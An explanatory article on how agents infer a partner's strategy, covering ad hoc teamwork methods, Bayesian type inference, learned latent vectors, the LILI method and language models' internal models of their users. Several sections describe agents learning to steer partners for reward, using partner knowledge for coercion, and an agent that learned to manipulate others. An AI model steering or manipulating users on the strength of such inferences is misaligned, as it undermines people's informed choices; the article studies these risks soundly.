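# Agents that infer their partner's strategy: user models, tailored influence and auditing

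## What it means for an agent to model its partner

Partner modelling means inferring from past dealings with another agent what that agent is like and what it will probably do next. Researchers who build game-playing programs usually call it opponent modelling, and those who work on robots and teams call it agent modelling. The modelling agent may be a robot or a chatbot, and its partner may be a machine or a person.

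*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey et al., 2020) describes an autonomous car that shares a commute with the same human driver every day. The car is meant to slow the traffic behind it when there is congestion or construction ahead. On some mornings the human slows down too, but on others, typically after the car has braked for no visible reason, the human overtakes. The car can measure speed and steering angle but not intentions, so it has to infer from many mornings of readings which kind of driving to expect today. It can brake at once if the human will slow down with it, but does better to slow gradually if the human is inclined to overtake.

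The other case, which involves only text, comes from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower to a language model and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model quotes the euro, although the user never named a currency. Two observations support calling this an inference about the user. The model's answers are consistent with each other (asked for "the capital", it gives Paris), and they change with the cue, so that a mention of Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing brings answers set in Japan. The guess may be wrong, since American tourists also mention the Eiffel Tower.

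Although the car has months of evidence and the chatbot has one sentence, both must infer a hidden fact about the other party from indirect signs, then choose what to do based on that guess.

### Terms and notation

The *ego agent* is the agent that does the modelling, here the car or the chatbot. Its *partner* is whoever it interacts with, whether a teammate, an opponent or a human user.

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error rather than from examples of correct actions. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions to increase the total reward over time. A partner complicates learning because the reward depends partly on behaviour that the ego agent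 neither controls nor fully observes.

- A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability that the ego agent takes action a in state s.
- The *reward* at step t is rₜ. The car earns reward when it holds the driver behind it to a safe speed.
- The *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as one received now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps off is worth about a third of its face value.
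- The *interaction history* h is the record from which the ego agent infers its partner. For the car it consists of one trajectory per morning, τᵢ = (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …). For the chatbot it is the messages so far.
- A *type* θ is one of a set of possible ways a partner may behave, each with its own rule for choosing actions: π(b | s, θ), where b is the partner's action. "Follower" and "overtaker" would be two types.
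- A *latent strategy* zᵢ is a hidden variable, usually a short vector of numbers, that summarises how the partner behaves during interaction i. In the commuting case it stays constant for a morning and may change before the next: zᵢ₊₁ ~ f(· | zᵢ, τᵢ). In words, tomorrow's strategy depends on today's strategy and on what happened today.
- A *best response* BR(z) is the policy that earns the ego agent the most against a partner whose strategy is z.

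Types and latent strategies serve the same purpose and differ mainly in whether researchers list the possibilities in advance. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) traces the move from types to latent strategies in ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must collaborate with strangers without prior coordination. Early researchers wrote the types by hand as small programs or learned them from data as decision trees; one group took its types from assignments submitted by a large number of students. The ego agent then assumes that a new teammate belongs to one of these types and infers which one, most often by Bayesian updating, which shifts belief towards the types that best predicted the teammate's actions. In more recent work, a neural network turns observations of the teammate into a vector, so nobody has to name the types, but people can't directly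 read what the vector means.

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict those judgements, and the model is then trained to produce answers with a high predicted rating. Choi and colleagues argue that this naturally leads to models of the user, since an answer tailored to its reader tends to score better. Their argument rests on incentives rather than measurements. Predicting text already rewards guesses about who is writing, so only a comparison of models before and after the feedback stage could show how much that stage adds.

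### Predicting, characterising, recognising and influencing

"The system models its partner" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the rest.

Modelling a partner can mean only predicting its next action. A car can predict that the driver behind will brake, because the light ahead is red, without inferring what sort of driver this is. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines "understanding" another agent broadly enough to include this. On this definition, an agent understands another when it adequately takes into account the other's behaviour, or the beliefs and preferences behind it, and the prediction may be implicit. A policy that evolution or trial and error has fitted to other agents' habits qualifies, even if nothing inside it represents another agent.

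A stronger form of modelling is to infer a partner's lasting traits or strategy. Dafoe and colleagues explain that knowing the partner's full strategy is, in principle, enough to find and sustain cooperation. But a full strategy covers every situation that might arise, which is far too much to compute in most games, and the partner may have reasons to misrepresent it. It is therefore often more useful to infer the causes of the partner's behaviour. An inferred trait also applies to situations that have not come up before. For example, a chatbot that takes its user to be French can tailor its answers about currencies, capitals and where to renew a driving licence.

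Recognising a particular individual differs from inferring a trait such as "French", which millions of people share. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *user awareness in frontier models* that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code put the user's e-mail address into the text the model processes, and that models can identify some authors from writing style alone. If the person is well known, a name lets the model draw on whatever its training data contained about them, so a single line can be as informative as a long history of interaction. An obscure person's name may add almost nothing.

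Unlike the other three, planning to change the partner requires an estimate of how the partner's strategy responds to the ego agent's own conduct, which is the function f above. Suppose that in the commute example the human is following today. With invented numbers, braking hard earns the car a reward of 3 this morning but turns the human into an overtaker for good, so every later morning earns 0. Braking gently earns 1 every morning. A car that plays the best response for today brakes hard. A car that also counts future mornings compares 3 with 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), and brakes gently whenever γ is above two-thirds. It then cultivates the driver's trust because doing so increases its total reward. Xie and colleagues stress that their method includes no separate reward for influence. The influence arises because the agent adds up rewards across interactions and the partner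 adapts between them.

An attempt to influence a person is *tailored influence* when it draws on what the system has inferred about that person. The chatbot that quotes prices in euros inferred a trait and used it to answer a question, but it did not try to influence the user. Showing that a system steers its users takes further evidence.

### Where a user model can sit

A *user model* is what a system has inferred about its user and uses to choose its responses. It can be stored in three places, which differ in who can read it and what it takes to remove it.

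Many assistants keep a stored profile, made up of readable records or memory files that the software inserts into the model's context. *Tailored to you* (2026) used such profiles to study how personalised language models affect people over time. Its personalised chatbots received either summaries of earlier conversations or descriptions based on a survey, along with an instruction not to speculate further about the participant. The study therefore leaves out what it calls "second-order" personalising, in which a model adjusts to its own inferences, and findings about profiles may not apply to that kind of personalising.

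A model can also infer facts about a user within a single conversation, without a stored profile or any change to its weights. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) demonstrates this with Google's Gemini. A user tells the chatbot that they are in Paris, then asks whether they can swim "here" and which museums are nearby. The user then deletes the messages that name the city and asks for a paragraph for a job application that states a preferred city. Gemini still writes Paris. It can infer the city from its replies about the Seine and the Louvre, which are still in the transcript, so no hidden memory is involved. But the user presumably expected that deleting the messages would remove the fact too. This is a single exchange, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Such an inference ordinarily lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the software writes it to memory and it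 becomes part of a stored profile.

By "user model", Choi and colleagues mean a network's internal representation of the user, encoded in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports such representations in four models of 1 to 24 billion parameters, from French, Chinese and American developers. Users in the test conversations mentioned only a name, an occupation or some preferences, but the activations still encoded demographic attributes along particular directions. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found similar directions in several open-weight chatbots, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers read these representations with probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and test them by steering (editing the activations to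 see whether behaviour changes).

The test matters because a network can encode a user attribute that never affects its answers. Choi and colleagues therefore compare what they read from the activations with the model's *revealed belief*, which is the assumption about the user implied by its answers to follow-up questions. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it is assuming that the user is in Japan. They compare against this assumption rather than the truth about the user because a mistaken assumption shapes the answers just as much as a correct one.

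A user can delete a line from a stored profile or a transcript, but with a transcript the agent may still infer the deleted information from the remaining text. The user cannot view or edit the agent's activations, since even reading them requires access to the network itself.

### Why cooperation needs partner models, and why exploitation does too

An agent in a two-player zero-sum game does not need a model of its opponent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) restates the standard result that an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A model only adds the chance to win more from the opponent's mistakes. Agents with shared goals have no such guarantee, because there may be many good solutions that are incompatible with each other. For example, it is safe for everyone to drive on the left or for everyone to drive on the right,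 but drivers who follow different conventions can collide.

Hammond and colleagues tested the effect of mismatched driving habits with two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles (move right) and the other on Indian rules (move left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, whereas models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The comparison shows how much mismatched habits hurt performance, but not how much of that loss could be recovered if each driver had a model of the other. Mirsky and colleagues report a similar weakness in agents that learn as a team, which often do well together but badly with teammates they have never met.

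A small game from Dafoe and colleagues shows how valuable knowledge of a partner can be. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row picks D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does, while Row does better by matching Column's choice. If Row thinks Column will pick C with probability p, Row's expected payoff is p − 0.1(1 − p) from C and 1 − p from D, so Row should pick C only if p is above roughly 0.52. If Row knows nothing about Column and guesses fifty-fifty, it picks D while Column picks C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. If Row knows Column's preferences, it picks C, and both get 1.

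Row can use the same knowledge that made cooperation possible to work out that Column would lose 0.5 if Row walked away, and therefore how much Row could demand for staying. Carrying out the threat would hurt Row too, so Row would need some way of making it believable.

Dafoe and colleagues write that understanding others is often essential for cooperation and just as essential for successful coercion, meaning getting something through threats or force, because it reveals the target's weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues list modelling other agents among the remedies for failed coordination, but they also warn that interacting agents exploit one another's weaknesses and grow more capable in the process. They cite an experiment in which an agent learned to manipulate others over a shared communication channel. The essay *Language Models Model Us* observes that keeping up a deception also takes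 a good model of what the listener believes, because a deceiver who says something the listener finds unbelievable loses the listener's trust.

Better insight into each other can even undermine cooperation between agents that aren't trying to exploit each other. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. In each round, each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose both players know the number of rounds, know that the other knows it, and so on for at least as many levels as there are rounds. Then each can reason backwards from the last round and defect from the start. With fewer levels of mutual knowledge, this reasoning doesn't reach the first round, and cooperation can survive.

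Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that improvements in cooperative skill add up, while improvements in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train hard and the balance between them stays the same. This is plausible for parties that improve together, but much less reassuring for a person and a chatbot, because the chatbot's growing insight into the person does not give the person matching insight into the chatbot.

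Choi and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for that unequal case: personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. But users are rarely informed, because they cannot see what the model has inferred. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests instead that researchers favour skills that robustly improve welfare over those that are dangerously dual-use. Its examples, like the earlier ones from Dafoe and colleagues, include trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. These help agents to trust what they hear. Only reputation systems come close to partner modelling, and they use a shared record of conduct rather than one agent's private inferences about another.

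## Inferring which known type a partner is

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) made ad hoc teamwork a formal research challenge. Its example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several passers-by rush to the injured rider. They all want the same outcome, but some have no common language, and nobody knows who has a phone, who can run fast or who knows first aid. A helper with some first-aid training should examine the rider, unless another helper is a doctor, and then the first should do something else. Each person's best action depends on what the others can do, and they have to work that out while helping.

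Mirsky and colleagues define the problem by two assumptions besides the lack of prior coordination. The ego agent cannot reprogram its teammates, although its actions may influence them. All the agents share the main objective, even if some also have goals of their own, like a footballer who gets a bonus for scoring.

Stone and colleagues propose comparing two candidate agents by drawing a task and a competent team at random, removing one member, and letting each candidate fill the gap in turn. The candidate whose teams score higher over many draws is the better teammate. They also sketch an agent with a toolbox containing one tool for each class of teammates, and some way of identifying which class it has met. The type-based method uses probabilities to identify the class.

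### From a list of types to an action

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013) generalized the method as Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. It is named after John Harsanyi, who in 1967 described games in which each player has a hidden type, and Richard Bellman, whose equation defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow.

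The designer first supplies a list of types. Each type's rule covers every possible history, so the ego agent can plan even for situations it has never met. The agent starts with a prior P(θ), which is a probability for each type before any evidence. Whenever the partner acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the likelihood, the probability which that type gave to the action. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior:

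P(θ | h) = c · P(θ) · π(b₁ | h₁, θ) · π(b₂ | h₂, θ) · … · π(bₜ | hₜ, θ)

Here bₖ is the partner's k-th action, hₖ is the history before it and c is the rescaling constant. The agent then picks the action a with the highest expected value:

E(a) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) Σ_b π(b | h, θ) · Q(a, b)

Q(a, b) is the reward for this pair of actions plus the discounted value of the best play afterwards. The sum weights each type by its posterior probability, so the agent takes every type into account rather than only the most likely one.

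Suppose two robots keep meeting in a warehouse corridor, and one of them, the ego robot, gets past only if it takes the side the other leaves free. Robots of type A go left with probability 0.8 and robots of type B with probability 0.3. The ego robot starts with equal priors on the two types and sees its partner go left, left, then right.

| Partner's move | Likelihood so far, A | Likelihood so far, B | Posterior for A |
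|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| left | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| left | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| right | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.67 |

The last posterior is 0.128/(0.128 + 0.063), or about 0.67. The chance that the partner goes left next is therefore 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, about 0.64, so the ego robot should keep right.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, found that the choice of prior can affect payoffs in the long term, even after evidence comes in, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

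The main guarantee comes from a theorem that the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 and Albrecht and colleagues extend to this setting. If the agent's beliefs give some probability to everything that has a real chance of happening, a condition called absolute continuity, its predictions of future play eventually become correct, whatever it does itself. A list of types meets this condition if it includes the true type with a prior above zero. However, the agent may predict correctly without identifying the true type. For example, if followers and overtakers differ only in how they react to hard braking, a car that never brakes hard will predict either perfectly but never learn which one is behind it.

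### A partner who is not on the list

Researchers often put the true type on the list, as in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019). Outside an experiment nobody can promise that. Suppose the other robot in the corridor actually goes left with probability 0.55. It is neither an A nor a B, but the posterior has nowhere else to go. In the long run it tends to certainty on whichever type has the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, a measure of how much worse that type predicts each move, on average, than the true probabilities would:

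D = 0.55 ln(0.55/q) + 0.45 ln(0.45/(1 − q))

where q is the type's probability of going left. D is 0.159 for A and 0.135 for B. The posterior therefore tends to certainty on B, which predicts a left turn only 30% of the time. The ego robot then keeps left and gets past in 45% of meetings, when keeping right would have got it past in 55%.

The ego robot's predictions were perfect before it saw any evidence, and updating on evidence made them worse. With equal priors, it initially gave a left turn the correct probability, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

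The posterior also does not move smoothly to B. The two divergences are so close that A remains more probable than B whenever more than 56.1% of the moves so far have been to the left. After 1,000 moves, the chance of this is still about one in four, and the posterior for A is then usually above 0.99. Two identical robots could therefore watch the same partner on different days and end up almost certain of different types, one of A and the other of B.

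This case breaks Kalai and Lehrer's condition, which covers statements about the infinite sequence of moves as well as finite runs. Both types allow any finite run of lefts and rights. But over the infinite sequence, the real partner is certain to go left in 55% of moves, and that has probability zero under either type.

The posterior can't show that none of the types fits, because it only compares them with each other. The agent can detect a poor fit by comparing each type's predictions with the data. If 55 of 100 moves go left, B, which predicts about 30, is off by more than five standard deviations, and A, which predicts about 80, is off by more than six. Albrecht and colleagues' algorithm automates this kind of check by testing, during play, whether a hypothesised type could plausibly have produced the observed actions. It was highly accurate in their experiments and took little computing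 time.

Even a complete list of types can fail if the partner switches between them. A robot that tosses a coin before every move to decide between A and B also goes left 55% of the time, and the posterior probability of one of them again approaches 1, because multiplying the likelihoods assumes a single fixed type. This matters for human partners, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy allowed for people switching between simple types in their experiments. Albrecht and colleagues prove that other ways of combining the evidence can recognise such mixtures.

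### Types taken from earlier partners

A designer can build types from the agent's past teammates instead of inventing them. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) does this with an algorithm called PLASTIC, which has two versions. PLASTIC-Model learns to predict each past teammate's actions and uses those predictions to plan its own. PLASTIC-Policy learns one policy for each past team, then infers which policy suits the new team. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) introduced PLASTIC-Policy for simulated robot football.

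Planning works in a grid game where a team hunts prey, even though the game has about 10¹³ states. In football, positions are continuous and the results of actions are uncertain, so ready-made policies scale better. But each policy fits a whole team, so a new mixture of familiar players requires models of the individual players.

PLASTIC also updates its beliefs more cautiously than Bayes' rule. If a type gave probability p to the observed action, PLASTIC multiplies its belief in that type by 1 − η(1 − p). This is Bayes' rule when η = 1, but with a smaller η no single action can eliminate a type, which is sensible when every type only approximates how the partner behaves. In the corridor, after the actions left, left, right, the belief in A is 0.58 with η = 0.5, compared with 0.67 under Bayes' rule.

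This milder rule still can't identify a partner whose type is missing from the candidates. When the partner is the robot that goes left 55% of the time, the ego robot again becomes certain of a wrong type, this time A. That belief is just as wrong, but it makes the ego robot keep right, which happens to be the better side. Albrecht and colleagues study when an agent with wrong types can still finish its task, and even play optimally. Roughly, it can if, at each step, the probabilities that matter for the task are the same in the interaction it expects as in the actual one.

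Models of past partners can help an agent predict a partner it has never met. Barrett and colleagues measured this on a scale where 1 means that the agent knows its teammates' action probabilities exactly before meeting them, and 0 means that it does no better than treating all actions as equally likely. For hunters programmed by students, hand-written types scored 0.098. Models learned from the students' agents scored 0.301, and 0.280 when the researchers left out the model of the current team. So nearly all the benefit came from having a varied stock of realistic teammates, not from having met the current team. The full tests used more than 40 unfamiliar teams in the hunting game and seven in football. The researchers did not try to make new teams resemble old ones, but report that the teams were still similar enough for PLASTIC to adapt quickly.

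*RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) tested PLASTIC on an easier task, in which the partner's true type was always one of five candidates. The task used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering dishes. The ego agent observed its partner for 20 steps of a 400-step episode, named a type, and then played the policy trained for that type. In three kitchens, PLASTIC identified the type correctly 81%, 69% and 58% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, was right 96%, 69% and 81% of the time, and the language model GPT-5 was right 92%, 77% and 96% of the time when it could look up examples of each type.

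In the smallest kitchen, the regression identified the partner's type correctly 96% of the time, but the agent that used it scored about 130 points, compared with 188 for an agent that knew the type from the start. The ego agent plays a policy meant for a default partner during the first 20 steps, and Wallace and colleagues suggest that a pair can struggle to recover from a bad start.

A correct type can also mislead if it groups together partners who differ. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pet-boarding shop whose owner has two ways of treating cats. The first gets good feedback from 600 of 1,000 customers and the second from 500 of 1,000, so the first looks like the better response to the type "cat", but the second works better for both kittens and adult cats. The table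 shows how this can happen, using an invented split between kittens and adult cats that fits the totals.

| | Adult cats | Kittens | All cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 |
| Second treatment | 160 of 200 (80%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 500 of 1,000 |

The owner tried the first treatment mostly on adult cats, which are easier to please, so its results look better than they should. More data collected the same way would not correct this. Xing and colleagues correct it by weighting each kind of partner by its share of the type, regardless of which policy it was paired with. Half of these cats are adults, so with this weighting the first treatment scores 45% and the second about 61%.

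### Types as learned vectors

A longer list makes it more likely that some type is close to the partner's actual strategy, but somebody has to write or train each type. A learned vector can take any value between types, so it could, in principle, represent a partner who goes left 55% of the time as a point between A and B.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) uses such vectors for open teams, whose members come and go during the task. Its method, graph-based policy learning, has three parts. The first infers a type vector for each teammate from its behaviour. The second uses the vectors to predict what the teammates will do next, and the third estimates the value of each combination of actions by the whole team. Averaging those values over the predicted actions gives the value of each of the ego agent's actions. This is the formula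 for E(a) with one vector per teammate in place of the sum over listed types. All three parts are graph neural networks, which can process any number of agents, so a new teammate doesn't require a new network.

Agents trained this way earned significantly more reward than agents trained with standard reinforcement learning, including when teammates came and went in a pattern absent from training. When some teammates were out of sight, particle filters, which keep many weighted guesses about the hidden situation, best identified which unseen teammates were present. Agents using autoencoders, networks that learn to compress observations and reconstruct them, still earned more reward because the autoencoders' vectors better captured the teammates' actions and the rest of the situation.

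*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark from the University of Texas at Austin and Google, can be used to test whether a learned partner vector is useful. It compares three ways of training an ego agent. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has no explicit partner model, while LIAM and MeLIBA add a vector inferred from the interaction history. All three trained for the same number of steps on each task (30 million, or 60 million in one kitchen), and each was tuned on teammates used in neither training nor the final test. This was practical because the library trains 300 copies of LIAM in about two hours, which the paper estimates would take more than 200 hours with the older software.

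The vectors helped in one of three games. In a foraging game, all three methods did about equally well. In a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, LIAM and MeLIBA did markedly worse than PPO. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than PPO. The paper hypothesizes that this is because Overcooked has roles. A partner who carries onions and one who delivers dishes call for quite different responses. In the other games, PPO may learn what it needs about the partner without a separate training objective, in which case the extra objective only interferes with learning. This hypothesis fits the results and suggests that a partner model helps when the best response changes sharply from one partner to another.

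*JaxAHT* divides each agent's return by the best return known for its teammate, because a low return may mean either that the ego agent is poor or that no agent could do well with that teammate. To estimate the best return, the paper trains a new agent with each teammate alone. Agents trained with many different teammates sometimes score higher, so the supposed best response is not always the best, which is a problem for any algorithm that relies on such estimates.

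### Unfamiliar teammates in unfamiliar kitchens

In-context reinforcement learning uses no separate partner model. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reads the interaction history and outputs the next action, so any inference about the partner happens inside the network. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests two such methods in a harder version of Overcooked, where each cook sees only part of the kitchen, recipes change and wrong deliveries lose points. Algorithm Distillation trains the network on records of another agent improving from random to expert play with one teammate, in the hope that the network will improve in the same way with a new teammate. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action from an interaction history.

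The training data, about 150 million steps, came from games with 80 teammates trained with reinforcement learning. The test teammates were hand-written programs from four families, ranging from cooks that get almost nothing done alone to ones that can do the whole job. The tests covered both the training kitchens and new ones. The table gives the mean returns.

| | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random actions |
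|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

These poor averages partly reflect the teammates. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the two trained methods scored within 0.2 points of each other with every teammate family. With the most capable family, both scored 40 and random actions scored between 35 and 40, so the teammate evidently did nearly all the work. The other two kitchens are more informative, but their results conflict. In one, the trained agents averaged −7.9 and −15.9 while random actions scored 0, so the trained agents must have been delivering wrong dishes. In the other, they averaged 5.5 and 9.1, compared with 0.2 for random actions.

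The stronger evidence against in-context inference is that returns did not rise over 100 episodes with the same teammate. Longer histories, larger networks and a view of the teammate's actions brought small or inconsistent gains. Jing and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to identify the teammate and play one average policy with every teammate. Flat returns are weak evidence about inference where the teammate does all the work or where nobody could score. But the networks also failed with unseen teammates trained with reinforcement learning, so the switch to hand-written programs cannot fully explain the failure.

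*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) makes the partner model more explicit by defining each type as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether the partner can chop or deliver. Ten capabilities give 1,024 types and twenty give more than a million, without anyone having to write them out. The estimate also carries over to new tasks, since a partner who can't handle plates can't do so in any recipe.

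Calculating the exact likelihood would take too much computation, so the method approximates it by simulation. After each task, it samples 500 possible rows of capabilities, simulates how a pair with those capabilities would have planned and done the task, and keeps the rows whose simulations resemble what happened. It treats the partner as having a capability if more than half of the kept rows include it.

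In a simulated household with twenty capabilities, the errors almost vanished within five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that its partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% with a fairly capable partner, and to below 5% with a much more limited one. In Overcooked, the method still misjudged roughly two capabilities in ten after five tasks. It assigned the partner fewer impossible actions, but two of the three partner types still had to correct it almost as often. Many plans earn about the same in that game, so knowing what a partner can do doesn't show which plan it will choose.

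Inferring people's capabilities was harder still. Fifteen participants played 225 games under artificial restrictions, and the method was used to infer those restrictions from the recordings. It usually kept fewer than ten of its samples per task, because people seldom did what the planner would have done, and it misjudged between 46% and 75% of the capabilities. A revised version, which compares each sample with up to 50 different plans, cut the error to between 27% and 39%. For participants who could not handle the three vegetables, however, its 29% error was about the same as that from assuming they could do everything, which would have been wrong about 30% of the time because they lacked three of the ten capabilities.

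## Learning a partner's strategy without labels and steering it

Most of the methods above need a list of types or capabilities, or at least a view of the partner's actions. Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), a method developed by Xie and colleagues, uses only the agent's own states, actions and rewards. The agent learns from these to predict how its partner will behave next time and, in some tasks, to change that behaviour to its own advantage.

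### How LILI finds the strategy

LILI treats each interaction as a hidden-parameter Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. The hidden-parameter version adds a quantity that the agent can't observe but that affects the results of its actions. Here that quantity is the partner's strategy zᵢ, which affects both the probability of each next state, T(s′ | s, a, zᵢ), and the reward, R(s, zᵢ). The commuting car therefore treats the human driver as part of its environment, where the same braking may slow the traffic one morning but not another, depending on the driver's strategy.

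The partner's strategy changes only between interactions, according to the function f from the first section, which Xie and colleagues call the latent dynamics. So the agent faces a long series of decision processes, and its actions in each one help determine the next.

Two neural networks learn the strategy together. The encoder, E, reads the trajectory of the last interaction and outputs eight numbers, which serve as the prediction of zᵢ. (It ignores the previous strategy, although f depends on it, because the trajectory usually reveals what that strategy was.) The decoder reads those eight numbers along with a state and an action from the new interaction, and predicts the next state and the reward. Training adjusts both networks to make what actually happened as probable as possible:

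maximise Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ), where zᵢ = E(τᵢ₋₁)

The decoder makes up for the missing labels. Suppose the agent is looking for a hidden target and moves to the top of the field. It earns a high reward if the target is there and a low one if it is at the bottom. The state and action are the same in both cases, so the decoder can predict the reward only if zᵢ contains the target's position. The encoder can supply that position only if it has learned how the target moves from one interaction to the next.

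Training does not push the encoder to represent anything about a partner beyond their effect on what the agent experiences. A driver's reasons for overtaking need not appear in the vector z unless they change what the car experiences, and two partners with different intentions may get the same z if they affect the agent in the same way.

The last component is a policy π(a | s, zᵢ), which chooses actions based on the predicted strategy. The agent computes zᵢ before the interaction starts and keeps it fixed throughout, so it can't respond to a partner who changes strategy midway.

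### Why steering appears although nothing rewards it

The policy learns to maximise its rewards over the whole series of interactions:

maximise Σᵢ γⁱ · E[Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ)]

E now stands for the expected value, and γ discounts whole interactions rather than single steps. R is the ordinary task reward. As in the commuting example, any incentive to influence the partner comes from the later interactions in the sum.

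Suppose the partner's present strategy gives the agent a reward of 1 per interaction and another strategy would give 3. The agent needs one interaction, with a reward of 0, to get the partner to switch. With a discount factor of γ, leaving the partner alone gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), while steering gives 0 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3γ/(1 − γ). Steering gives the higher total whenever γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 for leaving the partner alone and 27 for steering. An agent that values only the current interaction has a γ of 0, so it gets 1 for leaving the partner alone and 0 for steering. It never steers, however well it can predict the partner. The same reasoning applies to language models trained on user feedback, if the training counts rewards that depend on how the user changes.

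The threshold also depends on how long the effect lasts. If the partner reverts after one good interaction, the agent has to switch it again every second interaction. The agent's rewards are then 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, and steering is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/2.

A high γ gives the agent a reason to steer its partner only if the partner reacts to the agent and some of the partner's strategies are worth more to the agent than others. Xie and colleagues compared full LILI with a short-sighted version that maximises only the current interaction's reward. The two versions performed equally well in three games where the agent had nothing to gain from steering. In one, the agent had to land a spacecraft, and the landing site alternated between two places whatever the agent did. In the other two, both driving games, the other car's choice of lane depended on the agent, but every lane was equally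 good for the agent.

### What LILI did against scripted opponents

In the Point Mass task, steering did help the agent. The agent has 50 steps to get close to a hidden target on a circle, and it always starts off-centre, so some parts of the circle are nearer than others. Before the next interaction, the target moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) around the circle, clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it finished outside.

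The best competing method went to the centre of the circle, a safe choice for an agent that doesn't know where the target is. Short-sighted LILI reached the target accurately each time, wherever it had moved. Full LILI learned to stop slightly short of the target or overshoot it, so that the target moved back and forth near the agent's starting point. This made it somewhat less accurate but kept every trip short. Full LILI's average reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that was told the target's position and −5.05 for soft actor-critic, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm on which LILI builds.

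The method tolerated noise fairly well. When the target's step varied randomly, with a standard deviation as large as the average step, the reward fell only to about −1.7. The method had more trouble with longer memories. In another test, the target looked at where the agent had finished in the last N interactions and followed the majority. The encoder received the same N trajectories.

| Past interactions that the target responds to | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
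|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LILI's average reward | −0.72 | −0.90 | −1.74 | −3.23 | −3.05 | −4.49 |

At 11 interactions, LILI was hardly better than soft actor-critic, which scored −5.16. Xie and colleagues expect people to react to only a short history because human reasoning is limited, but they did not test this. They also note that if the partner is a reinforcement learner, its strategy may not be predictable at all, and it could be learning to steer the agent in return.

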